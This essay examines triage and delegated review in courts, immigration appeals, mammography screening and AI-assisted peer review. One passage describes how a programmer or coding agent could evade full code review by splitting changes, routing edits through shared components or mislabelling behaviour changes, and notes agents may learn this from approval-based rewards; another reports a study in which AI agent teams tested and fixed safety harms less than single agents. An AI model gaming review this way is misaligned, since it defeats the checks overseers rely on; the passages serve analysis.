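With a good screen the reviewers find twice as many faults as they would without one. With a useless screen they find fewer. If the screen sends a share x of the faulty items to the full track, reviewers find 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) of them. This is more than 35% only if

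x > (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.31

The screen must therefore put at least 31 or 32 of the 100 faulty items on the full track, where random sorting would put 20. The screen needs that margin because reviewers usually find more faults in the first few minutes of reading than in later ones. If every minute between the second and the thirtieth were equally useful, they would find 26% of the faults in 7.6 minutes, the same as with random sorting, and any screen better than chance would be worth using. If they could find half the faults in 7.6 minutes, the screen would have to put half of the faulty items on the full track.

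A failing screen would be hard to notice from the fast track's results alone. Reviewers there would find two faults in 8,000 items with the good screen and eight with the random one, and both numbers would seem reassuringly low.

The calculation also assumes that sorting takes no time. The Ninth Circuit's inventory takes half an hour per item, so using it on 10,000 items would take 5,000 hours, about four times the whole review budget. It made sense for appeals because each one can take hours of a judge's time and staff time is cheaper. Half an hour is too long to spend deciding whether a code change should get two minutes of review or thirty, so an institution with many small items has to sort them by a simple rule or by machine.

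### A screen that worked

In Sweden's breast cancer screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI system sorted the images first. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10 (Live Science, *'A second set of eyes'*). One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas in the images for the radiologists.

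Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.0 without it, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. False alarms did not rise significantly. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%, close to the 50% reduction they would have got by having one person read every image instead of two.

Finding more cancers does not by itself show that the radiologists missed fewer, but the trial could measure that too, because a missed cancer usually shows itself later. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has failed to detect them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without,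 or about 82 women compared with 93. A difference that small could be chance, but the trial set out to show that AI-supported reading was not worse, and it did. Some of these tumours will have grown after the screening, so radiologists did not miss every interval cancer, but random assignment should make such tumours equally common in both groups.

Appeals courts have neither of these advantages. A wrongly affirmed decision does not produce a symptom within two years, and no court has randomly assigned appeals to full or reduced review and compared the results with the right answers.

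Even in the Swedish fast track, a radiologist read every image in full and could see what the AI system had marked. Those marks may account for some or all of the extra cancers found. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) provides evidence on the sorting alone, from 1,254 cancers and about 12,600 clear examinations. The AI system gave its top score to 80% of the cancers and only about 9% of the clear examinations, which is far better than the example above requires.

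But it gave the top score to 93% of the cancers that radiologists had caught and only 40% of interval cancers. A newer version may not help with interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), an upgrade raised the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. An institution will therefore overrate its screen if it tests it only on faults its reviewers have already found.

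### Sorting papers and vulnerability reports

Scientific venues are under pressure to try something similar. Jessica Hullman's *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) cites reports that ACL, a computational linguistics conference, received more than 17,000 submissions in its latest cycle, up from about 10,000. The machine learning journal TMLR now gets as many papers in 19 days as it used to in 60.

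Hullman separates two uses of AI in sorting papers. A program can look for breaches of integrity, such as plagiarism, invented citations, or missing code and data. It can also look for signs of quality: a plan registered in advance, a statistically significant result, and a result that survives changes in the analysis. The first use is less controversial because an invented citation is a fault in itself, while the signs of quality are only proxies. A trivial study can show all of them, and good theoretical or exploratory work may show none. Hullman argues that a decade of efforts to reform science, after many published results failed to replicate, has not produced a short list of detectable signals that picks out good work.

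Triage may not need a good proxy. In the example, the proxy only has to place 31% of the faulty items on a track that holds 20% of all items, and quite a weak signal might do that. But an editor can't tell whether a proxy is good enough without knowing what hidden quality it is supposed to indicate, how reliably it does so, and what decision will follow from it. Hullman, who does not want to ban AI from review, asks the makers of AI review tools to state all three for each signal.

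Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, add that the right signal depends on what fills the queue. Validity checks catch flawed papers but let through papers that are correct and unimportant. In their mathematical model of a journal, the value of sorting by significance, relative to checking validity, equals the ratio of unimportant papers to flawed ones, with some adjustments. A journal that receives 3,000 unimportant papers and 500 flawed ones would gain about six times as much from better sorting by significance as from better validity checks.

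They also describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and founded a journal. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 drafts whose flaws had been corrected. At these rates, referees screening the items in the example would send about 69 of the 100 faulty items and about 6,200 sound ones to the full track, which has room for 2,000. Sixteen drafts of each kind are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that text alone may not be enough to sort on.

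Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, allow a stronger test. The reporter can supply a short program that triggers the flaw, and the project can run it against the current version of the software. A machine can also check whether the code quoted in the report exists. These are integrity checks in Hullman's sense. Passing them shows that something is wrong with the software, but not that an attacker could reach the flaw in ordinary use. A report that fails them may still describe a real weakness, because the reporter may not be able to write a program that demonstrates it.

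The other signals are weaker. A project can sort reports by the severity the reporter claims, the part of the software affected, or how often the reporter has been right before. A good record is a sensible reason to read someone's report first, but it works much like legal representation in the appeals courts, and a newcomer with a serious finding waits behind regular contributors with minor ones.

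### What submitters can do about the screen

The way submitters try to influence a screen depends on its default outcome. An author who fears a quick rejection wants the paper to look important, and someone hoping for a reward wants a vulnerability to look severe. When the default is approval, as it often is for code changes, the submitter gains by making the change look harmless. A programmer or a coding agent can split one large change into ten small ones that each fall below the size limit for full review. They can also avoid the files that trigger full review by changing a shared component that those files depend on, or describe a change in behaviour as tidying up. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because an agent may pick up these habits if its training rewards it for getting its changes approved.

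Good presentation is the most general way to pass. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language editor had improved them, although clearer writing may also have made the papers' contributions easier to see. In their model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation, and reviewers respond to both. A journal encourages substantive work only if the weight its reviewers give to presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold, and that threshold falls as presentation takes less effort. A harmless review process can therefore become harmful even if the reviewers don't change their behavior. Bichler and Gopal recommend that journals commit to judging the contribution separately from the writing. Reviewers who ignore polish will sort slightly less accurately, however, because it does carry some information about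 quality.

Hullman thinks any automated rule for allocating attention can be gamed, and that a venue should choose its signals based on the behaviour they will encourage. If a conference gives more attention to papers that pass a robustness check, it will receive more robustness checks, whether or not they improve the papers. This problem did not arise in the Swedish trial, because a woman gains nothing by making her mammogram look healthier than it is. The trial's results show how well a score can sort items that nobody has tailored to it. A score for papers or code may sort equally well in its first month but much less well a year later, once submitters have learned what affects it.

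## Giving the first reading to staff or to an AI system

In most appeals courts, a staff attorney reads a fast-track case first and drafts a decision, and the judges start from that draft. A journal that sends its reviewers an AI report with each manuscript works in much the same way. In both cases, the person who decides saves time by starting from an earlier reading.

Giving the first reading to staff or to an AI system can go wrong in three ways. Reviewers may read the item but rely too heavily on the draft, which psychologists call anchoring. They may approve the draft without reading the item. Or everyone involved may assume that someone else has checked it. A judge who anchors might do better by forming a view before seeing the draft, but that won't help if the judge never opens the file.

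### From a staff draft to three votes

For *The Mechanics of Federal Appeals*, Levy interviewed judges, clerks of court and senior staff attorneys in five federal circuits around 2010. In all five, a staff attorney usually wrote a memorandum on the case and a draft decision, three judges voted on the draft, and any one of them could send the case to oral argument instead. But the circuits differed in how many cases they handled this way and how closely the judges worked with the staff.

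| Circuit | Share of decided cases not set for argument | How judges handled the staff's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. | 20–30% | Met about twice a month to discuss 6 to 24 cases, with the staff attorney present |
| First | 71% | Voted in turn, without meeting |
| Second | 45% | Voted in turn, with a week for each judge |
| Third | 17–27% | Voted without meeting, in no set order |
| Fourth | 88% | Voted separately on about 60% of these cases and heard staff present the rest by telephone |

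In the Fourth Circuit's telephone conferences, staff presented the cases they considered most straightforward. They wrote a draft decision for each but no memorandum, and the judges decided 45 to 75 appeals in one conference. Levy doesn't give the minutes per case, but if a conference filled an eight-hour day, 75 appeals would get about six minutes each, compared with 20 minutes for each of the D.C. Circuit's 24. The Fourth Circuit's judges also received the briefs and the decision under appeal, so their total time per case depended on how much they read beforehand.

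The D.C. Circuit had a quicker procedure for appeals that its staff thought truly frivolous. A staff attorney put ten to twenty of them in one memorandum, with a brief abstract and a proposed order for each. If the chief judge agreed with the orders, two more judges received the memorandum. When an abstract leaves out a good argument, all three judges will miss it unless one of them reads the file.

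When judges vote in turn, later voters can rely on their colleagues' votes as well as the staff's draft. In the Second Circuit, a voting sheet passed from one judge to the next, so the last judge saw the draft and two colleagues' votes before deciding. A Third Circuit judge told Levy that the court had avoided voting in turn to limit this influence, but its judges still copied their votes to one another, so a late voter could see the earlier votes. Keeping votes sealed until all three were in would prevent this without taking more of the judges' time.

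### Posner's criticism and the case for staff work

Richard Posner, a judge on the Seventh Circuit in Chicago, retired in September 2017 after a dispute about staff attorneys. In *Reforming the Federal Judiciary*, published that month, he argued that the court treated people without lawyers badly and relied too much on inexperienced staff to handle their appeals. He had offered to review the staff's memoranda before they went to the panels, but his colleagues had refused. Diane Wood, then the chief judge, replied that the court's other judges all thought highly of the staff attorneys and considered their work as good as that of the judges' own clerks.

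Levy's interviews give some support to the defence. The Second Circuit's staff attorneys on the non-argument calendar handled only immigration cases, so they would have known that law better than a clerk who saw such cases occasionally. Specialists who see hundreds of similar cases are also better able to treat them alike. In the First Circuit, it was not unusual for judges to rewrite a draft substantially or reach a different result, which they could hardly have done without looking into the case.

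Judges can also ask for more information or argument. In the Fourth Circuit, they could tell staff to write a full memorandum on a case presented by telephone, or send the case to argument, though they rarely did the latter. But a judge will ask only when something in the draft raises a doubt, and a clear, confident draft that omits the appellant's best argument raises none. Good staff will make fewer such omissions, but judges can find the remaining ones only by opening some files that seem to need no further attention. Posner's proposal has the same problem, because an extra judge who read only the memoranda could correct poor reasoning but would not know what the memoranda had left out.

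### The Louisiana petitions

Judges on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, a state court separate from the federal Fifth Circuit, reportedly stopped reading petitions from prisoners who challenged their convictions without a lawyer. State law required three judges to review each petition. *The Wrongful Conviction Scandal That Never Happened* (Rubin, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes how the court abandoned this review.

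At a monthly meeting in 1994, Judge Edward Dufresne proposed to oversee these petitions himself, unless they were "special or unusual". The minutes cover the plan in two sentences. Jerrold Peterson, the staff director, then wrote 15 stock rulings, mostly one or two sentences long, for an assistant to paste into the court's orders. Three judges agreed to let these rulings go out under their names.

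Overload does not explain this well. The court had received 235 such petitions in the previous year, or about one per working day, and had the lowest caseload of the state's five appeals courts. The court that covered New Orleans received 1,031. Dufresne's longtime clerk told Rubin that choosing three judges for every petition had become cumbersome. Another former clerk said the judges had never intended to grant these prisoners anything. The court also collected at least $1.7 million in fees from the petitions. Louisiana courts generally charged $50 for each one, usually paid by the local government where the conviction took place, but by 1999 this court was charging $300.

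Peterson revealed the arrangement. In May 2007 the judges moved to dismiss him for trying to influence a case. He wrote to them, to the state commission that investigates judges and to the *Times-Picayune*, and killed himself at the courthouse on May 21. His letter alleged that no judge had reviewed any criminal petition from a prisoner without a lawyer, and that Dufresne had signed the rulings "without so much as a glance". The newspaper reported his death without mentioning the letter.

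Prisoners learned of it later from Karla Baker, a lawyer who had received the minutes and the list of stock rulings from Peterson. According to ProPublica, they had long been suspicious because this court's denials arrived within days and always used the same wording, while other courts took months. Anyone comparing filing dates with decision dates could have noticed this years earlier. A software manager can look for similar signs, such as approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the code.

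Rubin, using court records, counts at least 5,000 petitions over 12 years, whereas The Marshall Project's *His Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* (2019) puts the number at nearly 300. The lower figure is probably the number of prisoners who asked the state's supreme court for help, since ProPublica reports that 299 had done so by October 2008 and that another 155 followed. Many of these 454 people had filed several petitions, so they may account for considerably more than 454 of the 5,000.

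The prisoners wanted an independent review. In *State v. Cordero*, an order of October 3, 2008, the Louisiana Supreme Court instead accepted a plan from the court that had denied their petitions. The order covered denials from February 1994 to May 2007. The court that issued them would choose panels of three at random from five of its own judges, who it said had played no part in the earlier process, and exclude its other three judges. One justice dissented and wanted judges from other appeals courts to do the work. The new panels took three years and found about a dozen procedural mistakes, but otherwise upheld the denials. The Marshall Project reports that no petitioner won relief.

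Nathan Brown's case makes it harder to believe that this could be because Peterson's stock rulings had nearly all been correct. Brown was serving 25 years for attempted aggravated rape and argued that his lawyer should have insisted on a DNA test. The court rejected his petition within a week, in one sentence. On the second review, its judges decided that not using DNA evidence had been part of the lawyer's trial strategy. DNA testing later identified another man as the attacker, and Brown went free in 2014 after almost 17 years in prison. According to ProPublica, the court denied the claims of at least five people in those years whom other courts later exonerated. The Marshall Project counts at least eight wrongful convictions.

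Brown lost both times, so a judge's reading may not have helped him the first time. The second review also does not show how many of the original denials were wrong, because judges of the same court carried it out and had reason to protect its reputation. In December 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear another prisoner's case, *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed because Schexnayder had not properly raised the issue in the lower courts, but wrote that the second review "raises serious due process concerns".

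### How well AI systems review papers

An AI system can read every item in full without getting tired, which could make it a better first reader than overworked staff. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI systems each wrote up to five criticisms per paper and could consult its supplementary files and any code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

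| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. Only GPT-5.2 beat the best human on the combined measure by a statistically significant margin. Most of the AI systems' incorrect criticisms arose because they didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated minor flaws. Stronger models have since replaced all three AI systems.

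Kim and colleagues regard the limit of five criticisms as a handicap for the AI systems, but it may also have helped by making the systems leave out their weaker points. Human reviews contained nearly nine criticisms on average. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. Because journals had eventually published all 82 papers, the study can't show how well AI reviewers recognise a paper that a journal should reject.

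The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When a criticism from one AI reviewer was paired with a criticism from another, both made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for human reviewers. Review length explains some of this difference, because longer lists produce more pairs that can't match, but not all of it.

Overlap matters because a panel catches more than one reviewer would only if its members miss different things. If three reviewers each miss 40% of the faults in a paper, independently of one another, all three will miss only 6.4% of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all miss the same faults, the panel still misses 40%. The AI reviewers fell between these two cases. One of them raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had raised. Three independent reviewers with that success rate would have raised about 61%, but the three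 AI systems together raised 46.3%. Part of the shortfall may come from points that are hard for any reviewer to spot.

A single AI reviewer on a human panel avoids this problem. It raised about as many of a human reviewer's points as a second human did (27.1% compared with 25.8%), and about a quarter of its criticisms were ones no human had made. An editor choosing three reviewers would therefore lose little variety by using an AI system for one of them, but would lose a good deal by using it for all three.

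Kim and colleagues' human and AI reviewers worked separately, so the study does not show what happens when a person starts from an AI system's work. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance.

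Teams with an AI assistant reproduced results about as often as teams without one, but they found significantly fewer major errors, though still 0.4 more per team than AI-led teams. A later version of the study is titled *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). Anchoring could explain why the assistant did not help, since people may stop looking once ChatGPT has given them a plausible account of the data. Or the assisted teams may have lost time writing instructions for it. The experiment used models from before 2025, so its results are a poor guide to how much current systems would help or hinder.

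### When every reviewer starts from the same report

Many reviewers already use AI without the editor's knowledge. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes an estimate by the maker of the Pangram detector that AI systems wrote 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference in full, or 15,899 reviews, and had some part in over half. A detector can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper and asked a chatbot to write up the conclusions from one who never opened it. If the fully AI-written reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviewers, about one paper in five would have at least two of them. An editor might take their agreement as independent confirmation even if the same model wrote both.

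Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, propose that journals bring this into the open. The journal would run its own AI review of every submission, and the authors could answer it or withdraw. Human reviewers would then receive the paper, the AI review and the authors' answer. In their mathematical model, each reviewer's final estimate of a paper's quality is a weighted average of the reviewer's own judgment and the AI review. If w is the weight on the AI review, A the variance of the AI's error, H the variance of one reviewer's own error and m the number of reviewers, the variance of the panel's error is

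V = w² × A + (1 − w)² × H/m

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, because all the reviewers share the AI's error. The weight that gives the most accurate result is (H/m)/(A + H/m), which is always more than zero and less than one, so in this model reviewers should neither ignore the AI review nor copy it.

Bhargava and colleagues give an example in which the AI review is less accurate than a human one. Three reviewers without AI have an error variance of 0.476. Two reviewers who share the same total time and give the AI review a weight of 20% have a slightly lower error variance of 0.463. The other rows in the table follow from the same formula and assumptions.

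| Panel, with the same total reviewer time | Weight on the AI review | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers | None | 0.476 |
| Two reviewers | None | 0.598 |
| Two reviewers | 20% | 0.463 |
| Two reviewers | 50% | 0.650 |
| Three reviewers | 20% | 0.385 |

With these numbers, two assisted reviewers do better than three unassisted ones only if they give the AI review between about 15% and 31% of the weight. A more accurate AI system would deserve more. Three assisted reviewers would do even better than two in the same total time, so the improvement comes from the AI review, not the smaller panel. A real journal might still prefer two, because each additional reviewer needs time to get to know the paper before contributing, which the example ignores.

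Nobody has measured how much weight reviewers would give such a report. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that journals test this by experiment. A journal could, for instance, ask some reviewers for a judgment before showing them the AI review, then measure how much their judgment changes. To limit anchoring, Bhargava and colleagues would forbid the AI system to recommend acceptance or rejection, and would show reviewers a list of possible problems first, with the evidence available on request.

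Their model also assumes that the AI's errors are as likely to favour a paper as to count against it. Errors in an appeals court's drafts may not be so balanced. A staff attorney who overlooks an argument will usually recommend affirming, so judges who rely on the draft will tend to miss the lower court's errors.

### When everyone relies on someone else's check

Adding layers of review can make each reviewer less careful. A staff attorney may expect the judges to catch an oversight, the judges may trust the staff to have read the record, and the third judge on a panel may trust the first two. They can all act in good faith and still leave the record unread. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

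In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents working alone and in teams. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents could not meet both requirements, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

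The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one to five points for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's results on one task therefore poorly predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another.

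In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, so they noticed less harm, and they were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Agents tended to keep to their assigned parts, which is often what a user wants. An AI system labelled the agents' behavior after learning how each run turned out, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The same behavior explained less of the gap in the news task.

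Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. None of these measures consistently brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. A group chat helped some of the more capable models on the sepsis task, but not dependably.

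Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety worked better. That agent could change any part of the program, including parts that belonged to other agents. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document before the work began that set out what safety required. With both, teams scored close to or above the single-agent level on the sepsis task. On the news task, they came within a few points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed eight points behind. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in general, since it did not lead them to test more.

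The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, and the teams were building software, not checking someone else's decisions. People who sign court decisions may also respond differently to being put in charge than the models did. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a third signature adds much when none of the three signers has a duty to read the file. A court could try the same remedy by making one judge on each panel responsible for reading the petition itself and correcting the draft. The Fourth Circuit already picks a lead judge at random for each panel, but that judge's special task is to send the finished decision to the clerk's office.

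## Summary decisions by a single reviewer

If only one of three reviewers reads the file, an institution could save the other two reviewers' time by letting one reviewer decide alone. The Board of Immigration Appeals made a change of this kind in 2002. The Board is part of the United States Justice Department and hears appeals from the decisions of immigration judges, who work for the same department and decide whether people must leave the country. Someone who loses before the Board can usually petition a federal court of appeals.

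### How one member replaced three

Three-member panels used to decide cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. New appeals and motions rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1984 to more than 28,000 in 1998, and in 1999 the Justice Department let a single member affirm some decisions without writing an opinion. *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), a later rule from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, recounts this history in its preamble and reports that the Board's output rose by 50% in fiscal 2001.

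The Board still had a backlog of about 56,000 cases in February 2002, when Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear it. Huang describes the changes that followed. In a March memorandum, the Board's acting chair extended the single-member procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals, which made up most of the Board's work. (A 2003 study of the changes by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, for the American Bar Association, reprints the memorandum.) In August the department required members to affirm without opinion whenever a case met the test for it. It also cut the Board from 23 seats to 11.

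The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026) sets out the test for a single member to affirm without a written opinion. The member must find that the immigration judge reached the correct result and that any errors were harmless. The member must also find that precedent squarely settles the issues or that the issues are too slight to need a written opinion. Affirming in this way endorses the result but not necessarily the reasoning. The immigration judge's decision becomes the department's final decision, and any court that hears the case reviews that decision.

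The Board doubled its output almost immediately. More of its decisions upheld deportation, and more than half came without any explanation.

It is less clear whether people got their answers sooner. In 2012 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the Board's parent office was reporting an average of 54 days for single-member appeals and 76 days for three-member ones, but started counting at different points. From start to finish, the averages were 372 and 361 days. Deciding the case was evidently a small part of the wait. Most of the rest was presumably spent on transcripts, briefs and time in a queue, which a faster reviewer does not shorten.

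### Why petitions to the courts rose fivefold

*The Second Circuit's "New Asylum Seekers"* (Palmer, 2006) reports that petitions against the Board's decisions rose from about 150 a month to about 770, starting in April 2002. This rise became known as the surge. The doubling of the Board's output explains only part of it. If people had challenged decisions at the old rate, twice as many decisions would have produced about 300 petitions a month, so the share challenged must have risen to roughly two and a half times its old level.

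A 2005 study by Palmer, Stephen Yale-Loehr and Elizabeth Cronin examined the surge, and Palmer lists its three possible explanations for the higher rate. More of the Board's decisions may have been final deportation orders, which the losing party can challenge. More of those orders may have concerned people who were not in detention. Or immigration lawyers and their clients may have changed their habits because the Board was issuing so many decisions and they were dissatisfied with its procedures.

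Only the last of these would be a fault of the procedure, and the first two could have raised the rate even if the Board had explained every decision. Huang attributes the rise both to the larger number of decisions upholding deportation and to the lack of explanation. The monthly totals don't show how much each contributed. But if the Board had only cleared its backlog faster, the rise in petitions should have been temporary, and the surge had not ended when Huang's data stop in late 2005.

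Most of the petitions went to the Ninth Circuit and to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Second Circuit received 7,723 of them in three and a half years, compared with 2,360 in the previous thirty years. Their share of its filings rose from 4% to 36%. Its total caseload grew by 56% between 2001 and 2005, but would have grown by only 3% without the petitions. The number of judgeships stayed at thirteen over the same period.

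The new petitions also required a different kind of work from the courts. Immigration judges often give their decisions orally, and the Board used to correct minor flaws in a written opinion before a court saw the case. Once it stopped, the courts had to work from the oral decision, without knowing whether the Board accepted the immigration judge's reasoning or thought it wrong but harmless. If the reasoning doesn't hold up, the court may have to send back a case that the Board could have affirmed on better grounds.

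Many of the petitions depended on whether an asylum seeker had told the truth. Between 2002 and July 2006 the Second Circuit published 41 opinions on credibility findings in asylum cases. It had never before published one that squarely reviewed such a finding. Palmer attributes the flaws the court found to overworked officials' habit of treating asylum claims as a mass and doubting them in general, without tying the finding to the evidence in the case. A Board member who has to write an opinion is likely to notice that sort of gap, but can share the general doubt and sign the decision if the only task is to decide whether the result is correct.

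A simple condition shows when a faster procedure saves time overall. Let s be the reviewer time saved on each decision, r the rise in the share of decisions that go to the next level, and c the time that the next level spends on each one. The change saves time only if

s > r × c

A modest rise in appeals can use up a large saving at the first level. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first level saves two hours per decision, the share appealed rises from 10% to 25%, and each appeal takes the court 15 hours. The court then spends an extra 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 hours per decision, which is more than the first level saves. The Justice Department had little reason to make this calculation, since it got the saving while the courts did the extra work.

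### The Second Circuit's answer

The Second Circuit had kept oral argument longer than any other federal court of appeals. In fiscal 1998 it heard argument in 85% of the agency appeals it decided on the merits in which the parties had lawyers, compared with 29% in the Ninth Circuit. In October 2005 it created a non-argument calendar for asylum cases. Jon Newman, a judge on the court, described the calendar in a 2009 article as a response to an unprecedented caseload problem. Huang cites that article as a source on the long tradition of oral argument that the court gave up.

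The Board and the Second Circuit both put a whole category of cases on a fast track, but the court kept three judges on each case, and any one of them could still send it to regular argument. The panel could also hear argument itself and decide in any form, including a published opinion. The court hired eight more staff attorneys who specialized in immigration to prepare the drafts. Four panels each took twelve cases in a typical week and tried to finish them within three weeks.

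By mid-February 2006 the Second Circuit's panels had decided 598 cases, ten of them in published opinions, and had sent 48 to regular argument, or 7% of the cases they had handled. The Ninth Circuit's screening panels returned 18% in the 1980s. The Second Circuit's lower figure is surprising, because no one had first picked out simple cases for its panels. Its judges may have transferred fewer cases because they could hear argument or set a precedent themselves. They may also have relied more on the staff's drafts.

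The court's immigration backlog fell from 5,164 cases to 3,242 in eight months. Palmer, who helped create the immigration unit and supervised it, credits a group of reforms that included the calendar. The other reforms appear to have caused much of the drop. If petitions kept arriving at the earlier average of 171 a month, the court must have closed about 3,300 cases in that time, but its judges decided only about 1,270. The rest ended in settlements, missed deadlines or summary dismissals. The court had become stricter about late briefs, and the Justice Department had begun to deliver case records on CD-ROM within weeks. Before that, petitions had regularly waited over a year for their records.

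### Dismissal by default

The Board's backlog returned, growing from 37,285 pending appeals at the end of fiscal 2015 to 202,946 ten years later. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued a rule under which the Board would dismiss almost every new appeal within 15 days of filing. An appeal would get full review only if a majority of the permanent members voted for it within the first ten days. The rule also cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10, with an exception for many asylum cases, and barred arguments that the first filing left out.

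The new rule went well beyond the changes of 2002. Under those changes, a member who affirmed without opinion still had to find that the result was correct, and an unread appeal waited in the backlog. Under the new rule, an unread appeal is dismissed by default. The backlog of new appeals can therefore no longer grow, however few the members read, so the most visible warning sign of overload disappears even though the members are still overloaded.

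One reason the Executive Office for Immigration Review gave was that, even with no new appeals, the Board would need more than four years to clear its backlog at the rate of the last quarter of fiscal 2025, when it completed 11,473 cases. Another was that adding members had not helped. The Board had completed only 8,405 cases in the first quarter of that year, with 28 members, and completed more in the last quarter, with 10 to 13 permanent members and six temporary ones. The office presents this as proof that a smaller Board can do more. Each member's decisions per working day also rose from about five to ten or eleven, and the figures don't show whether members became more efficient or less careful.

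The office reports that the Board sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits in almost two years, or about one in 450. This figure is incomplete support for the argument that, because the Board nearly always agrees with the immigration judge, people lose little when it stops reviewing their cases, and they reach a federal court sooner. It leaves out remands, in which the Board sends a case back. The office says that remands happen for many reasons, such as updating background checks, but does not say how many corrected a mistake. The low success rate also does not show that few appeals deserved to succeed, because the same members decided them, working at the same speed.

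The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations* (2026) summarizes a comment in which fourteen former Board members called the government's statistics "misleading, or perhaps entirely false." They predicted that "raw" oral decisions would go straight to the federal courts, followed by another surge of petitions and remands. The organizations that sued over the rule pointed out, according to their counsel, Democracy Forward, that the Board would have to dismiss appeals before the hearing had been transcribed. The office had promised that members would consider the entire record before them, but ten days after filing, that record would usually not include the witnesses' testimony.

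The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2026), which advocates for asylum seekers, argued that the burden would fall hardest on detained people and people without lawyers, who would have only days to find the legal errors in a decision and raise a $900 fee. Only a third of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024. The center also complained that the government had not considered improving immigration judges' decisions, which would give people less to appeal, or hiring more support staff for the Board.

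The office's reasoning about the likely number of court petitions is weak. It says that people who would have lost before the Board will go to court as they always have, and that cases the Board would have decided in the immigrant's favour could never have gone to court. But under the new rule the Board will dismiss many of the cases that immigrants would have won, leaving them with a deportation order and a good argument against it. The office concedes that more decisions a year may mean more petitions a year. The rule covers only new appeals, and the Board will be working through the old ones at the same time, so petitions from both groups will reach the courts together.

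The district court blocked the main parts of the rule on March 8, the day before they were to take effect. Judge Randolph Moss found that the department should have asked for public comment first. He did not decide whether the department may dismiss appeals by default, though The Law Reporters' *US Judge Blocks Trump Administration’s Attempt to Fast-Track Immigration Appeals* quotes his view that most people who appealed would almost certainly lose before their case "even begins".

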